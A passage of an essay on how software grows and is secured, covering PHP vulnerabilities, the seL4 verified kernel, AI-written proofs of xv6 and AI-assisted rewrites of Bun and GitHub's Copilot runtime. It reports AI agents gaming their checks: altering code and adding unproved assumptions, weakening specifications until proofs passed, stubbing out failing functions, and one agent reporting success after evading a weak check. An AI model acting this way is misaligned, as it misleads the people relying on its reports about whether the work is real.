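where τ is the average lifetime. With τ = 4, half the vulnerabilities are gone after 2.8 years and 8% remain after ten. About 2.6% survive for the 14.6 years that the PHP flaws lasted, or 12% if τ = 7 as in OpenSSL. A flaw as old as PHP's is therefore unusual but no freak. Large projects have enough vulnerabilities that some should last that long.

The formula also implies that old flaws are no easier to remove than new ones. With τ = 4, people remove about 22% of the remaining vulnerabilities each year, whatever their age. On this evidence, selection does remove flaws, steadily but rather slowly, while programmers keep adding new ones. Both studies probably overestimate its speed, because they can count only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found.

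Removing most flaws may not stop an attacker. Ross Anderson (2001), a security engineer at Cambridge, explained why in *Why Information Security is Hard*. Suppose, in round numbers, that a program has 100,000 flaws, all equally hard to find. An attacker with little time finds one. The defenders work far harder and repair 10,000, but if everyone searches at random, there is only a 10% chance that those repairs include the attacker's flaw.

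The PHP audits suggest that searches with AI are much less random than this. Three teams found the same underlying cause within two weeks, though they were not fully independent, because two had used the same model and OpenAI had paid for one of the audits. Still, if attackers use similar models, defenders are more likely to find the same flaws attackers will, which helps only if defenders repair them first.

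Repairs can easily fall behind reports. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that AI tools have made security reports much easier to write, and that PHP's security team gets far more of them than it used to. The increase may come from people finding old flaws, as they did with PHP2Shell, rather than from the code getting worse.

Between July and mid-October the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 other reports, about seven times as many, that were duplicates, did not reproduce or did not describe a vulnerability. AI helps to sort the queue, but a person decides every case and writes or reviews every patch. The team still had a backlog in mid-October.

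### Complexity or incentives

The security expert Bruce Schneier blames insecurity on complexity, whatever process produced it. In *A Plea for Simplicity* (1999), he argued that complex systems contain more flaws and more interactions, and are harder to understand and test. A program with ten settings that can each be on or off has 45 pairs of settings that might interact and 1,024 possible configurations. With 30 settings, it has 435 pairs and over a billion configurations, too many for any test suite to try. In late October, PHP's developers disclosed a further flaw that needed what they called "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*).

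If Schneier is right, planning makes software safer only when it keeps the software simple, and a planned system as complicated as PHP would be about as insecure. Unplanned growth would still matter indirectly, because it tends to add complexity. Some user wants each new feature, but hardly anyone asks for an old one to be removed.

Anderson argued instead that insecurity persists because the people who could prevent it don't bear the losses it causes. A software company that reaches the market first may win customers who then find it costly to leave, so companies have reason to release products early and fix them later. Buyers can't tell secure products from insecure ones, so they won't pay more for security. His best evidence came from cash machines. American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong, while British banks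 could usually leave the customer with the loss. The British banks became careless and suffered more fraud. The machines were much the same in both countries, so neither complexity nor the way the software developed can easily explain the difference.

PHP fits this account well in some ways. Businesses worldwide depend on it, but a small group of volunteers and contractors handles its security. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) says that a limited budget restricted the 2024 audit to the most critical parts of the code. A German public agency paid for the audit. If a company had paid instead, its competitors would have been protected too, without paying anything.

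Anderson's explanation conflicts with evolution less than it first appears to, because incentives strongly influence which changes developers keep. Developers keep what users reward, and users reward features and compatibility, which they notice every day. OpenBSD's developers inherited a lot of old Unix code that had been written without a single plan, but they rewarded security, and the number of reports of flaws in the old code fell. So a system can become safer without ever having had an overall plan, as long as someone with the power to reject changes cares about safety and does the work of looking for flaws.

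The history of the PHP repair allows a rough comparison of the two explanations. The developers knew about the memory problem from 2024 but did not repair it until after the reports of 11 August 2026, when they finished in ten weeks. The code was as complicated as before and the extensions as numerous, but the developers now had proof of harm, and the Foundation had money to let several people work on the problem full time. Incentives therefore seem to explain why the flaw stayed for the last two years, although the proof and the extra staff arrived too close together to separate their effects. Incentives explain much less about how the flaw got there or why nobody noticed it between 2012 and 2024. Paying for more work also did not make the engine any simpler, and the repair left a gap that the developers had to close in November.

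## seL4: a small kernel designed to be proved correct

In the 2001 argument about Linux, Torvalds gave L4 as an example of thorough design and said it was not very popular. seL4 is a later kernel from the same family. Its developers wrote a formal specification of what it should do, and in 2009 they completed a machine-checked proof that the C code meets that specification. Few programs fit the strict definition of design so well, which makes seL4 a good test of whether software designed this way can succeed outside a laboratory.

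### A kernel with almost nothing in it

Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's creators, gives the rule behind its design in *seL4*: a kernel should contain nothing that could run in user mode, the unprivileged mode in which ordinary programs run. seL4 therefore has no file system, no networking and hardly any drivers. It lets programs call and signal one another, controls which memory each can use, limits their processor time and passes on interrupts and hardware errors. This takes 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. At 500 lines an hour, an engineer could read them all in three working days, compared with 37 years for Linux.

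All other services run as separate programs. An attacker who takes over a graphics driver therefore controls only that program, and the kernel stops it from accessing the others' memory.

Programs still have to work together, and seL4 controls this with capabilities. A capability is a token, kept by the kernel, that grants certain rights to one object, such as a page of memory or a channel to another program. A program can use only the objects for which it holds capabilities. It can pass a capability to another program, with the same rights or fewer, and revoke it later.

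Mainstream operating systems instead keep lists of who may use what, which leaves a loophole. Suppose a billing service is allowed to write to the accounts file and also saves reports under any name a user gives it. A user with no access to the accounts file can ask the service to save a report under that file's name. The service then overwrites the accounts, because the operating system checks only the service's permission. With capabilities, the user would have to give the service a capability for the destination file, and this user has none for the accounts file.

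seL4 treats memory in the same way. At start-up it keeps a small fixed amount for itself and gives the rest to the first program. Any program that wants the kernel to create something, such as a new thread, must supply the memory for it. The kernel therefore can't run out of memory halfway through a task, which is how one of the PHP flaws arose.

seL4's designers planned it before writing its code, but their plan drew on years of trial and error with other kernels. According to Biggs, Lee and Heiser's *The Jury Is In* (2018), microkernels were popular in the 1980s but slow, and IBM lost two billion dollars on one such system. In 1993 Jochen Liedtke showed with L4 that a microkernel could be fast. Kernels in the L4 family then grew from about 6,000 lines to only 9,000 in 20 years.

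### From specification to machine code

The proofs connect three descriptions of the kernel:

1. **The specification** states what the kernel does in response to every request. Its developers proved that a kernel which follows it can enforce integrity (no program changes data without permission), confidentiality (no program learns data without permission) and availability (no program blocks another's access to resources).
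2. **The C code** does what the specification states and nothing more.
3. **The machine code**, which a compiler produces from the C code, behaves as the second proof assumes. A separate tool checks this, so nobody has to trust the compiler, which has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably some bugs.

In symbols,

behaviours(machine code) ⊆ behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(specification).

If no behaviour in the largest set changes data without permission, then none in the smallest set does either. Tests can't establish this.

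The first proof of the C code covered 8,500 lines. It took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, about 24 for each line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. In his 2018 blog post *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security*, Heiser estimates that seL4 cost two to three times as much as a similar system with ordinary quality checks.

The project's page *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. Unverified versions of the kernel, which support other hardware and features, have had defects, though fewer than normal software. Since the same project maintains both kinds of code, the comparison suggests that careful programming in a small kernel removes many flaws but not all.

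seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs. They assume that about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct. The hardware must work as its model predicts, and the code that manages its caches must be correct. Devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing, so a program might still learn a secret by measuring how long operations take. The proofs also apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core. Developers are still extending the proofs. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on them, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm.

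These assumptions have mattered in practice. *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical flaw that let a program with enough authority crash the whole system by requesting cache maintenance on a page of memory that was no longer in use. The flaw affected every earlier version on certain 32-bit Arm systems, including verified ones, because the proofs assume that cache maintenance works. The same release fixed a flaw in unverified code for Intel-type processors that could let an attacker run any code in the kernel. Neither flaw contradicts the proofs, and reviewers could tell from the list of assumptions where to look, but a system running a verified kernel could still crash.

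seL4 has also inherited mistakes. Its constant for the highest address available to ordinary programs means slightly different things on different processors. Correcting it would break existing programs and require new proof work, so the developers added a second constant and marked the first as outdated.

### Linux's worst flaws on a microkernel

Biggs and colleagues tried to measure how much a microkernel would improve the security of a system with all of Linux's functions. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that a public catalogue rated critical in late 2017, meaning a score of at least 9 out of 10 for ease of attack, harm and related factors. They then imagined such a system, built as separate programs on seL4 and running a flawless application that needed the network, storage and a display. For each vulnerability, they asked what an attacker could still do to that application.

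Two authors judged every flaw independently, and the third decided where they disagreed. Three flaws had too little information to judge, which left 112.

| Effect on the application | Example | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with any microkernel | A driver for USB devices over Wi-Fi | 33 | 29% |
| None, if the microkernel is verified | A mistake in memory protection | 12 | 11% |
| It loses a service | A crash of the network software | 19 | 17% |
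| An attacker can read or alter some of its data | Control of the graphics processor | 43 | 38% |
| The same as on Linux | A touchscreen driver that can overwrite a phone's start-up software | 5 | 4% |

An unverified microkernel would therefore have eliminated 29% of the critical flaws, and a verified one 40%. In all, a verified microkernel would have brought 96% below critical severity, because an attacker could no longer take over the whole system. Only the 12 flaws in the second row depend on the proof, so without it 95 of the 112 (85%) would still have dropped below critical. On these figures, most of the benefit comes from separating the services and only a small part from proving the kernel correct.

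The study has obvious weaknesses. Members of the group that builds seL4 wrote it, and nobody outside that group judged the cases. Their scoring was sometimes inconsistent. The paper's text describes one file-system flaw as a threat only to availability, while the full table lists it as a threat to confidentiality and integrity too. When a reader asked on Heiser's blog why two USB flaws had received different scores, Heiser replied that the details were hard to reconstruct after more than five years.

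More importantly, the study compares a real system with an imaginary one. It counts the flaws that Linux would lose but none of the new ones that programmers would introduce while rebuilding it. Commercial microkernel systems such as QNX have had critical vulnerabilities of their own. The study also assumes an application that protects itself against every service it uses, which it describes as a best case. The reported statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points may be too small, because the 115 flaws are not independent cases. By their identifiers, 74 of them date from 2016 or 2017, and many seem to come from a few families of drivers.

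The direction of the result still seems right. Moving a driver out of the privileged program limits what an attacker gains by exploiting it, and the 85% figure could be much lower and still be substantial. But the paper also calls monolithic design "a root cause of the majority of compromises", a claim that requires data on actual break-ins, which the paper did not study.

### What it would cost to prove Linux correct

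Heiser considers it impossible to verify Linux itself, because the effort grows with the square of the size. Linux had about 26 million lines when the study appeared. Scaling up from the first seL4 proof gives

11 × (26,000,000 / 8,500)² ≈ 103 million person-years.

Dividing the code into independent pieces would greatly reduce the work. If Linux consisted of 3,059 such pieces, each as long as seL4 was then, proving each one correct would take 11 person-years, for a total of about 34,000. That would occupy 3,400 people for ten years, which is a huge project but a conceivable one, since Linux 7.3 had nearly as many contributors.

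Neither figure is a forecast. The research behind the square law measured the size of specifications, and code size is only a rough proxy for specification size. A short routine for sharing processor time among programs may need far more specification than thousands of machine-generated definitions in a graphics driver. The calculation also extrapolates the law to a program three thousand times larger than seL4.

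The second figure is optimistic because the pieces of Linux call one another and share memory. The specification would have to cover every boundary between them, which would make it longer. A monolithic kernel also doesn't enforce those boundaries, so a proof about one driver would have to assume that no other driver overwrites its memory. seL4 guarantees this for the components that run on it, so engineers can verify one component without examining the rest. Within seL4 itself, however, the functions depend on one another so closely that dividing the proof would help much less.

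### Designed systems in cars, aircraft and drones

Torvalds's remark about L4 implied that thoroughly designed systems would stay marginal. By 2026 that was no longer true everywhere. The Chinese carmaker NIO has sold cars with seL4 since 2024, beginning with the ONVO L60. The company MEP uses it in a system for communication between aircraft and the ground, and Heiser reports that it runs in national security systems and has protected autonomous aircraft for years. At a security conference in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited hackers to steal an seL4-based drone, and none succeeded. *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) also describes work on satellites and military robots and an evaluation by the engineering company ABB. It reports that QNX, an unverified microkernel system, runs in more than 275 million cars.

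But these successes are in machines whose makers decide in advance what the software must do and face serious consequences if it fails. Torvalds's remark holds up much better for phones and servers, which have to run programs that nobody has thought of yet. Heiser admits that seL4 is hard to use because it comes without the services that applications need. He writes that most successful deployments involved either seL4's creators or companies that hired several graduates of his university.

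Regulation may change the incentives. The European Union is drafting a security standard for operating systems, and its drafters have accepted proposals from June Andronick of Proofcraft to include formal verification as a way to reduce risk. The earlier draft would still have required a company with a verified kernel to supply weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors.

To make seL4 easier to use, Heiser's group has built LionsOS, which provides drivers, networking and file systems as small modules, most of them under 500 lines. Its driver for one Ethernet controller, written by a second-year student, has 569 lines, while the Linux driver has 4,775. This slightly overstates the difference, because LionsOS uses separate modules to share the device among programs. The designers keep the modules short by writing each for a particular use, which is harder in a system that must adapt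 to any use.

If a device has no new driver, LionsOS can run a copy of Linux with its unmodified driver inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer. An attacker who breaks into that copy of Linux controls the device, but seL4 protects the rest of the system. Engineers at DornerWorks plan to do something similar with satellites. They will put all the old flight software into one virtual machine, then move the programs out one at a time, so that the system works at every step, as Torvalds demands of changes to Linux.

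In practice, then, engineers combine the two approaches, using a small designed kernel to limit the damage that a large system built piecemeal can do. The kernel does not make the copy of Linux inside any safer, so an intruder can still take whatever data that copy holds.

### Proofs written by AI

AI is now taking over the proof-writing that made seL4 so expensive. As recently as March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported that language models failed to prove a representative theorem from seL4, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof checker. The paper proposed a system that searches for a proof one step at a time and repairs errors by fixed rules.

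By September two MIT researchers had used AI agents to verify an entire kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes their work on xv6, a small Unix-like system for teaching. The system has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million, including generated files. The project took 102 days, including building the proof framework.

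In some ways this proof covers more than seL4's. It includes code running on several processor cores at once, the start-up code, the caches and a file system that must survive power cuts. For example, it establishes that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few permitted errors. It does not establish that the system will print anything, or that one program can't obtain another's secret data. Nobody wrote xv6 with verification in mind, so a program can be verified without having been designed for it, at least if it is small.

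If both researchers worked on all 102 days, they spent about 0.56 person-years, compared with 11 for the first seL4 proof. The comparison is rough because the two proofs cover different things, and it leaves out the cost of running the agents. At that rate, proving a 26-million-line Linux would take about 2,200 person-years if it were split into independent pieces, which a large company could fund, but 8.5 million person-years if it were a single piece. Good boundaries between pieces are therefore still needed even when proofs take less work.

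The method is itself a form of directed variation with strict selection. Many agents propose proofs in parallel, and a program called Rocq accepts only those in which every step is valid, so the researchers didn't have to read the proofs. The work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel, one in a program that runs on it, one in the official model of the processor, and one in a tool for translating that model.

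People still did much of the planning. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the agents poor at inventing abstractions. On the file system, the agents reasoned about the contents of individual disk blocks and got stuck until the researchers made them think in terms of files and directories. The researchers' instructions were about three times as long as their paper.

Some agents also tried to make the task easier. One couldn't complete a proof because the kernel had a bug the agent hadn't spotted, so it altered the code and added an unproved assumption. Others weakened a function's specification until the proof succeeded. The researchers reduced this behavior by keeping specifications and proofs in separate files. The final theorem also helped, because it would not follow if the specifications of different parts disagreed.

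Rocq did not catch a worse problem. Near the end, the researchers asked an agent to confirm that every part of the project was complete. It answered that the proof of crash safety was not. The theorem assumed that the computer restarted after every crash with a fresh disk, instead of the disk as the crash left it. The theorem was true and its proof was valid, but it was worthless as a guarantee about crashes. GenProg had similarly passed a sorting test with an empty list. An agent had noted the faulty assumption in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full.

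*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports similar failures in security software that AI agents wrote and verified. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 claims about the code, but one encoder worked for only one of its settings, and a routine for deriving encryption keys had values in the wrong places. The proofs were correct, but nobody had specified the properties that these defects violated. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

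### Whether the specification is right

An older page on seL4's website warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Heiser explains that no proof can close this gap, because people's expectations of a system are informal, and a proof can compare only formal statements. His group narrowed the gap by proving that the specification has properties such as integrity. But somebody still had to decide that these were the right properties and that the formulas expressed them.

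One xv6 bug shows the difficulty. The kernel's `kill` request ends the process with a given number. If a program called `kill` on process 0, which does not exist, the kernel marked an empty slot in its list of processes, and a later process that used the slot died as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's internal safety rules. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed the bug only because an accurate specification of what the code did looked strange. If they had let an agent write a specification to match the code, the proof would have succeeded despite the bug.

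Verification greatly reduces how much people have to judge for themselves. The theorem that xv6's file system stays consistent rests on 4,035 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines that model the processor. If those are right, nobody needs to check the rest of the 1.6 million lines. seL4's developers still run hundreds of tests on every change, partly to find out whether the specification describes the kernel they meant to build.

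Writing a specification is manageable for a microkernel because its users want only a few things from it, and most of those can be stated exactly. It would be much harder for PHP, whose users rely on thousands of functions and on some of its old mistakes. The specification would have to state which mistakes to keep.

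## Bun and GitHub's Copilot agent: large programs rewritten with AI

Engineers who rewrite a program in another programming language don't need to write a specification like seL4's, because they can use the old program as one. In 2026 two teams used AI agents for such rewrites, and each produced about 800,000 lines of new code. In one rewrite, agents examined every file of the old program. If machines can do that, it may matter less that the largest programs exceed what one person can plan or understand (premise 1).

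Experienced engineers used to warn against rewriting. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, recalls that in 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called it the worst strategic mistake a software company can make, with the browser maker Netscape as his example. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains why rewrites by hand overrun. While some engineers rewrite the program, others keep adding to the old version, and the team then has to rewrite the additions too. Suppose the rewrite would take T₀ months if the old program stood still, and each month that passes adds q months of further work. The total is then

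T = T₀ / (1 − q).

In the newsletter's example, engineers estimate nine months, and after nine months they still have about six months of work left. So q is two-thirds and T is 27 months, which fits the newsletter's figure of over two years. If agents do a year's work in 11 days, q falls to about 0.02 and the overrun almost disappears.

### Sixty-four agents and a test suite

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and gets over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in a year in a language called Zig. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Zig leaves programmers to release memory themselves, while JavaScript does it automatically, and that mixing the two had given Bun a long list of leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such memory mistakes. Sumner has an interest in the outcome, since he works for Anthropic,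 which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for the rewrite.

He decided to translate all 535,496 lines at once and as literally as possible, keeping the architecture. The work went as follows:

1. Sumner talked to Claude for about three hours about how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude wrote the conclusions up as a porting guide.
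2. Agents went through every data field in every file, traced how the program used it, and recorded how long its memory had to last. Two other agents criticised each entry, and Sumner read over the result.
3. Agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448. One agent wrote each translation, two looked for faults in it and another applied the corrections.
4. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors. A script sorted them by component, and up to 64 agents worked on them in four separate copies of the code.
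5. Agents ran the existing tests and repaired whatever failed. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On 14 May, 11 days after the start, every test passed on all six platforms and Sumner merged the new code.

At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked until steps 4 and 5. Within about two minutes of the first full run, agents sharing one copy of the code were setting aside and erasing one another's work, so Sumner forbade the commands they had used. Later, the stress tests crashed the machine several times.

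The reviewing agents saw only the changed lines, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught, for example, a translation that the compiler had accepted but that freed memory another library was still going to use. Withholding the author's reasoning makes a reviewer less likely to be persuaded to accept a mistake, but it can't help with mistakes that the model tends to miss both as author and as reviewer.

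Sumner puts the AI bill at around $165,000 at list prices, or 21 cents for each of the roughly 780,000 lines of Rust. That doesn't include the cost of the test suite, which already existed. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the rewrite.

### One component at a time

GitHub's Copilot is an AI coding assistant. Its runtime manages an agent's sessions, runs its tools and passes requests to a language model. The team wanted programs in six languages to be able to include the runtime directly, which was awkward while it depended on Node.js, a large program for running JavaScript and TypeScript. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't practical before agents.

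Toub's procedure was nearly the opposite of Sumner's. He replaced one component at a time, putting each new piece straight into the main version, where it worked alongside the remaining TypeScript. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, explains that Toub divided the work among agent sessions, each with its own branch and copy of the files. A session could start others, and 15 child sessions worked on the part that coordinates sessions, each on a separate branch. The existing end-to-end tests, which check the behaviour of the whole program, ran against the new code throughout.

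The rewrite took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (proposed changes). Meanwhile, the rest of the team kept adding features, and the company shipped 135 releases. Engineer's Codex reports that the AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and that Toub spent roughly three weeks on the work. GitHub advertised the rewrite as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026) argues in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues connected the runtime to other languages and reviewed the changes. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new runtime was three to six times as fast when it ran as a separate program.

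InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) also lists human review among the safeguards. But the average pull request contained about 6,250 lines of the final code. At the 500 lines an hour assumed earlier, a reviewer would need twelve and a half hours to read each one.

The GitHub project followed Torvalds's rule that every intermediate version must work. The Bun rewrite broke it, and for days consisted of a million lines that did nothing. Sumner chose this approach because a gradual rewrite needs temporary code to join the old and new parts, and because he had found in an earlier translation that doing everything at once worked better. Torvalds's warning was about redesigns, which discard old solutions to forgotten problems, whereas Sumner's agents copied those solutions line by line. His success therefore doesn't count against the warning, but it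 suggests that developers can make a very large change to a program in one step if they have thorough tests for the result.

### The old program as selector

Both rewrites involved directed variation and selection. Agents proposed code towards a goal, and the compiler, reviewing agents and tests filtered it. Each new program inherited nearly all its behaviour from the old one. Versions hardly competed with each other, because agents usually repaired a failed translation instead of discarding it for a better one.

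Sumner also applied selection at a second level, to the agents' instructions. When agents kept making the same kind of mistake, he avoided correcting the code by hand and instead changed their instructions and let them redo the work. This gave him much more control than a breeder has.

Sumner needed that control because the agents exploited a weak selector, as GenProg had with its empty list. When told to make every component compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. Before merging, he personally checked that the tests were running.

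The tests were unusually good. On Linux they make about 1.39 million checks, and because Sumner's team had written them in TypeScript, they worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. But even good tests can require behavior that was only an accident of the old code. One gave Bun a configuration file nested 25,000 levels deep and required it to report an error. The Rust version used less memory for each level and read the file successfully, so it failed the test.

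A different selector can produce a very different program from the same ancestor. Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, had a language model translate OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI from Rust into Python and used public benchmarks for such agents to guide the refinements. The original had 648,000 lines and the translation 41,000. Python is more concise than Rust, but probably not sixteen times as concise, so much of the difference must come from ready-made libraries or from things the translation doesn't do. A benchmark score won't fall if the translation loses a function that none of the benchmark's tasks uses.

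### What got past the tests

Engineer's Codex observes that an old program makes a good specification except for its hidden behaviour, which is what agents miss. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, likewise says that the files of an old system no longer fully describe how it behaves, because other teams have come to depend on things that nobody wrote down.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, all since repaired. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Zig runs the code inside an assertion (a check that something is true) in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent that the agents chose is left out of the version that users receive. One such assertion contained a necessary step, adding a file to a list, so a feature worked for developers but failed for some users.

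Another, more worrying fault involved the blocks of memory where Bun keeps long file names. The agents gave these blocks a temporary size of 64, when the original size was 2,048. A comment beside the number marked it as a stand-in until a later phase, but nobody replaced it. The limit on file names therefore dropped from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, which triggered an old counting mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code. Rust then stopped the program, which was less dangerous than what would have happened in the Zig version on Linux and macOS. That version had no such check and would have written past the end of its memory.

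Anyone who read that comment would have known the work was unfinished. Written explanations from agents are useful only if somebody reads them, and the researchers who verified xv6 had missed an agent's note in the same way.

Engineers can make the selector stricter. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Anthropic's Claude Code that runs the old and new programs on identical inputs, generates unusual inputs, and then plants defects to check whether the tests catch them. Planting defects is useful because it measures the tests as well as the program. The tool's best verdict is "PROVEN", but this means much less than it does for seL4, because it shows only that the two programs agreed on the inputs the tool tried, and an attacker will try others.

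### Escaping old decisions

The hopeful reading is that easier rewriting lets engineers restore a design that piecemeal growth has damaged, or impose one that the program never had. Sumner writes that until very recently a project like Bun could not switch languages once it had chosen one. He had considered strict rules for handling memory in Zig, but people would have had to enforce them through code review, whereas Rust's compiler enforces most of them. The agents also divided one large tangle of code into about 100 components with no circular dependencies.

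Some results support Sumner. The new version fixed 128 bugs that his team could reproduce in the old one. After building the same small project 2,000 times, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609. An earlier attempt to fix this leak in Zig had failed because the team could not be confident that the repair was safe. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Sumner writes that barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet public in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Anthropic was using the new version.

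Comparing the 128 repaired bugs with the 19 new ones is misleading, because users had had years to find the old bugs and only weeks to find the new, and the team went on improving the code after the translation was finished. Zig also may not have caused the old bugs. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, remembers Sumner as someone who tried many things quickly with mediocre engineering results, though he considers this a healthy way for young people to learn. Sumner says that other users of Zig did not have Bun's bugs. Still, a compiler that rejects careless memory handling should help hasty programmers most, including agents that write 1,300 lines a minute.

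The rewrite changed Bun's language but kept its architecture and visible behaviour. Agents might similarly translate PHP's engine into a safer language, but the new engine would still have to reproduce the internals and oddities that other people's programs rely on.

People also disagree about how far the method extends. Microsoft wants to get rid of a billion lines of older code and has advertised a goal of one engineer rewriting a million lines in a month. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise a program of several million lines in months. Sumner's pace of about 1.5 million lines a month beat Microsoft's goal, but he was translating a program he had started himself, and its test suite did not depend on the language the program was written in. A government or bank whose system predates its current staff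 may have neither advantage.

### Code that nobody has read

On the other interpretation, these projects produced a great deal of code that no person has read, and the engineers called it finished because it passed the tests. The table shows estimates of how much code the engineers could have read if they had done nothing else for eight hours every working day, or on all 11 days for Bun. It includes the product that Lopopolo describes, which OpenAI's agents wrote in five months with no older program to copy.

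| Project | New lines | Engineers directing it | Lines they could have read | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 1,009,000 | 1 | 44,000 | 4% |
| Copilot runtime | 800,000 | 1 | 290,000 | 36% |
| OpenAI's product | 1,000,000 | 3 | 1,100,000 | 110% |

The figure for Bun counts every line that the merge added. In practice all three shares were lower, because the engineers had other work to do. Jovanović says that no human read all 800,000 lines of GitHub's code. Sumner read a lot of the translation beside the original, but he mostly checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. This is a sensible way to find common mistakes, but it works poorly for rare ones. If he had read a random 4% of the code, he could have expected to come across fewer than one of the 19 faults.

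*Using AI agents in long-lived software projects*, an essay by a developer of software that has to last for decades, argues that nobody can meaningfully maintain 30,000 lines of AI code a day, and that such a codebase "has escaped human comprehension". Bun gained about 92,000 lines a day. The essay also rejects using agents to review other agents, at least for anything critical. It mentions production failures at Amazon and Microsoft, but gives too little detail to compare agent review with human review. An advertisement in Osmani's newsletter gives a somewhat more specific example. The company Teleport had 13 engineers spend three months using AI to find vulnerabilities in its own code. They built an elaborate system in which some agents searched for vulnerabilities and others disputed and judged the findings, but somebody who opened a single file and typed a plain request got better results.

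Sumner has a good answer to the charge that nobody understands the new Bun. The agents translated so literally that anyone who knew the Zig code can follow the Rust code, and his team finds the two very similar. People who understood the old program therefore understood most of the new one before reading it. This defence would not work for OpenAI's product, which had no earlier human-written version, or for the command-line tool in *I Shipped Rust, I Can't Write Rust*, whose developer moved it from Python to Rust, a language he says he can't write.

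The defence will also weaken with time, because Sumner plans to rework the code gradually into the style that Rust programmers prefer. That should make it safer but less like the program his team knows. Whether they still understand the code will depend on how much of the reworking they read. Neither rewrite is old enough to show what happens after years of further changes, and Bun's has been in the main version only since May.

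Bun does not really test premise 1. At 500 lines an hour, one person could read the old code in about seven months, which is long but possible, and Sumner already knew its structure. No single agent needed to understand all of it. Each worked on a file or a component and relied on the two shared documents for the rest, an arrangement much like that of Linux's maintainers. The agents took in 5.9 billion tokens (the units in which language models process text) of fresh input, which could have covered the old program about 1,100 times, assuming about ten tokens per line. That was enough for a translation, in which each piece of new code has an old piece to follow, but it gave neither Sumner nor any one agent an understanding of the whole program.

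A large program may be easier to secure, however, if engineers can confine the risky code to a part small enough for a person to read. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its memory checks in blocks marked "unsafe", which Bun needs to work with libraries in other languages. In July those blocks came to about 27,000 lines. One person could read them in seven working days, whereas in the old version a memory error could have been anywhere in half a million lines of Zig. This is a weaker version of what seL4 achieves with its small kernel. Rust doesn't protect the C++ code, which made up about a fifth of Bun before the rewrite, or prevent flaws that involve no memory error, such as PHP's register_globals, which let visitors set a program's variables. For those flaws Sumner's team relies on other checks. Since the merge it has completed 11 rounds of security review with AI, and a program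 that generates inputs has run Bun's parsers, the parts that interpret files, 100 billion times. Those runs led to about 15 repairs, which agents wrote and people reviewed.

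## AI agents that modify themselves

In the rewrite of Bun, agents changed the program while Sumner corrected the agents' instructions. A self-evolving agent does both jobs. It changes its own instructions or code based on experience and keeps the changes for later tasks.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, distinguish four parts that such an agent can change:

- the model at its core, which it can train further on tasks it has made up for itself
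- its memory, meaning notes on past work that it consults when a similar task comes along
- its tools, the programs it can run, including ones it has written or downloaded
- its workflow, the order in which it does things, such as writing three answers and then picking one

If θ stands for all four together, each task changes the agent according to

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r),

where τ is the record of what the agent did and r is the feedback it got. The function f can be as simple as a rule to write a note after every success.

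*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as self-evolving only if feedback steers its changes towards better performance, the changes outlast the session, and the agent makes them without a person approving each one. An agent that merely saves every conversation does not qualify, because nothing selects what it saves. The variation is therefore directed, as in Linux, but no maintainer has to approve a change before it enters the next version.

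### The Darwin Gödel Machine

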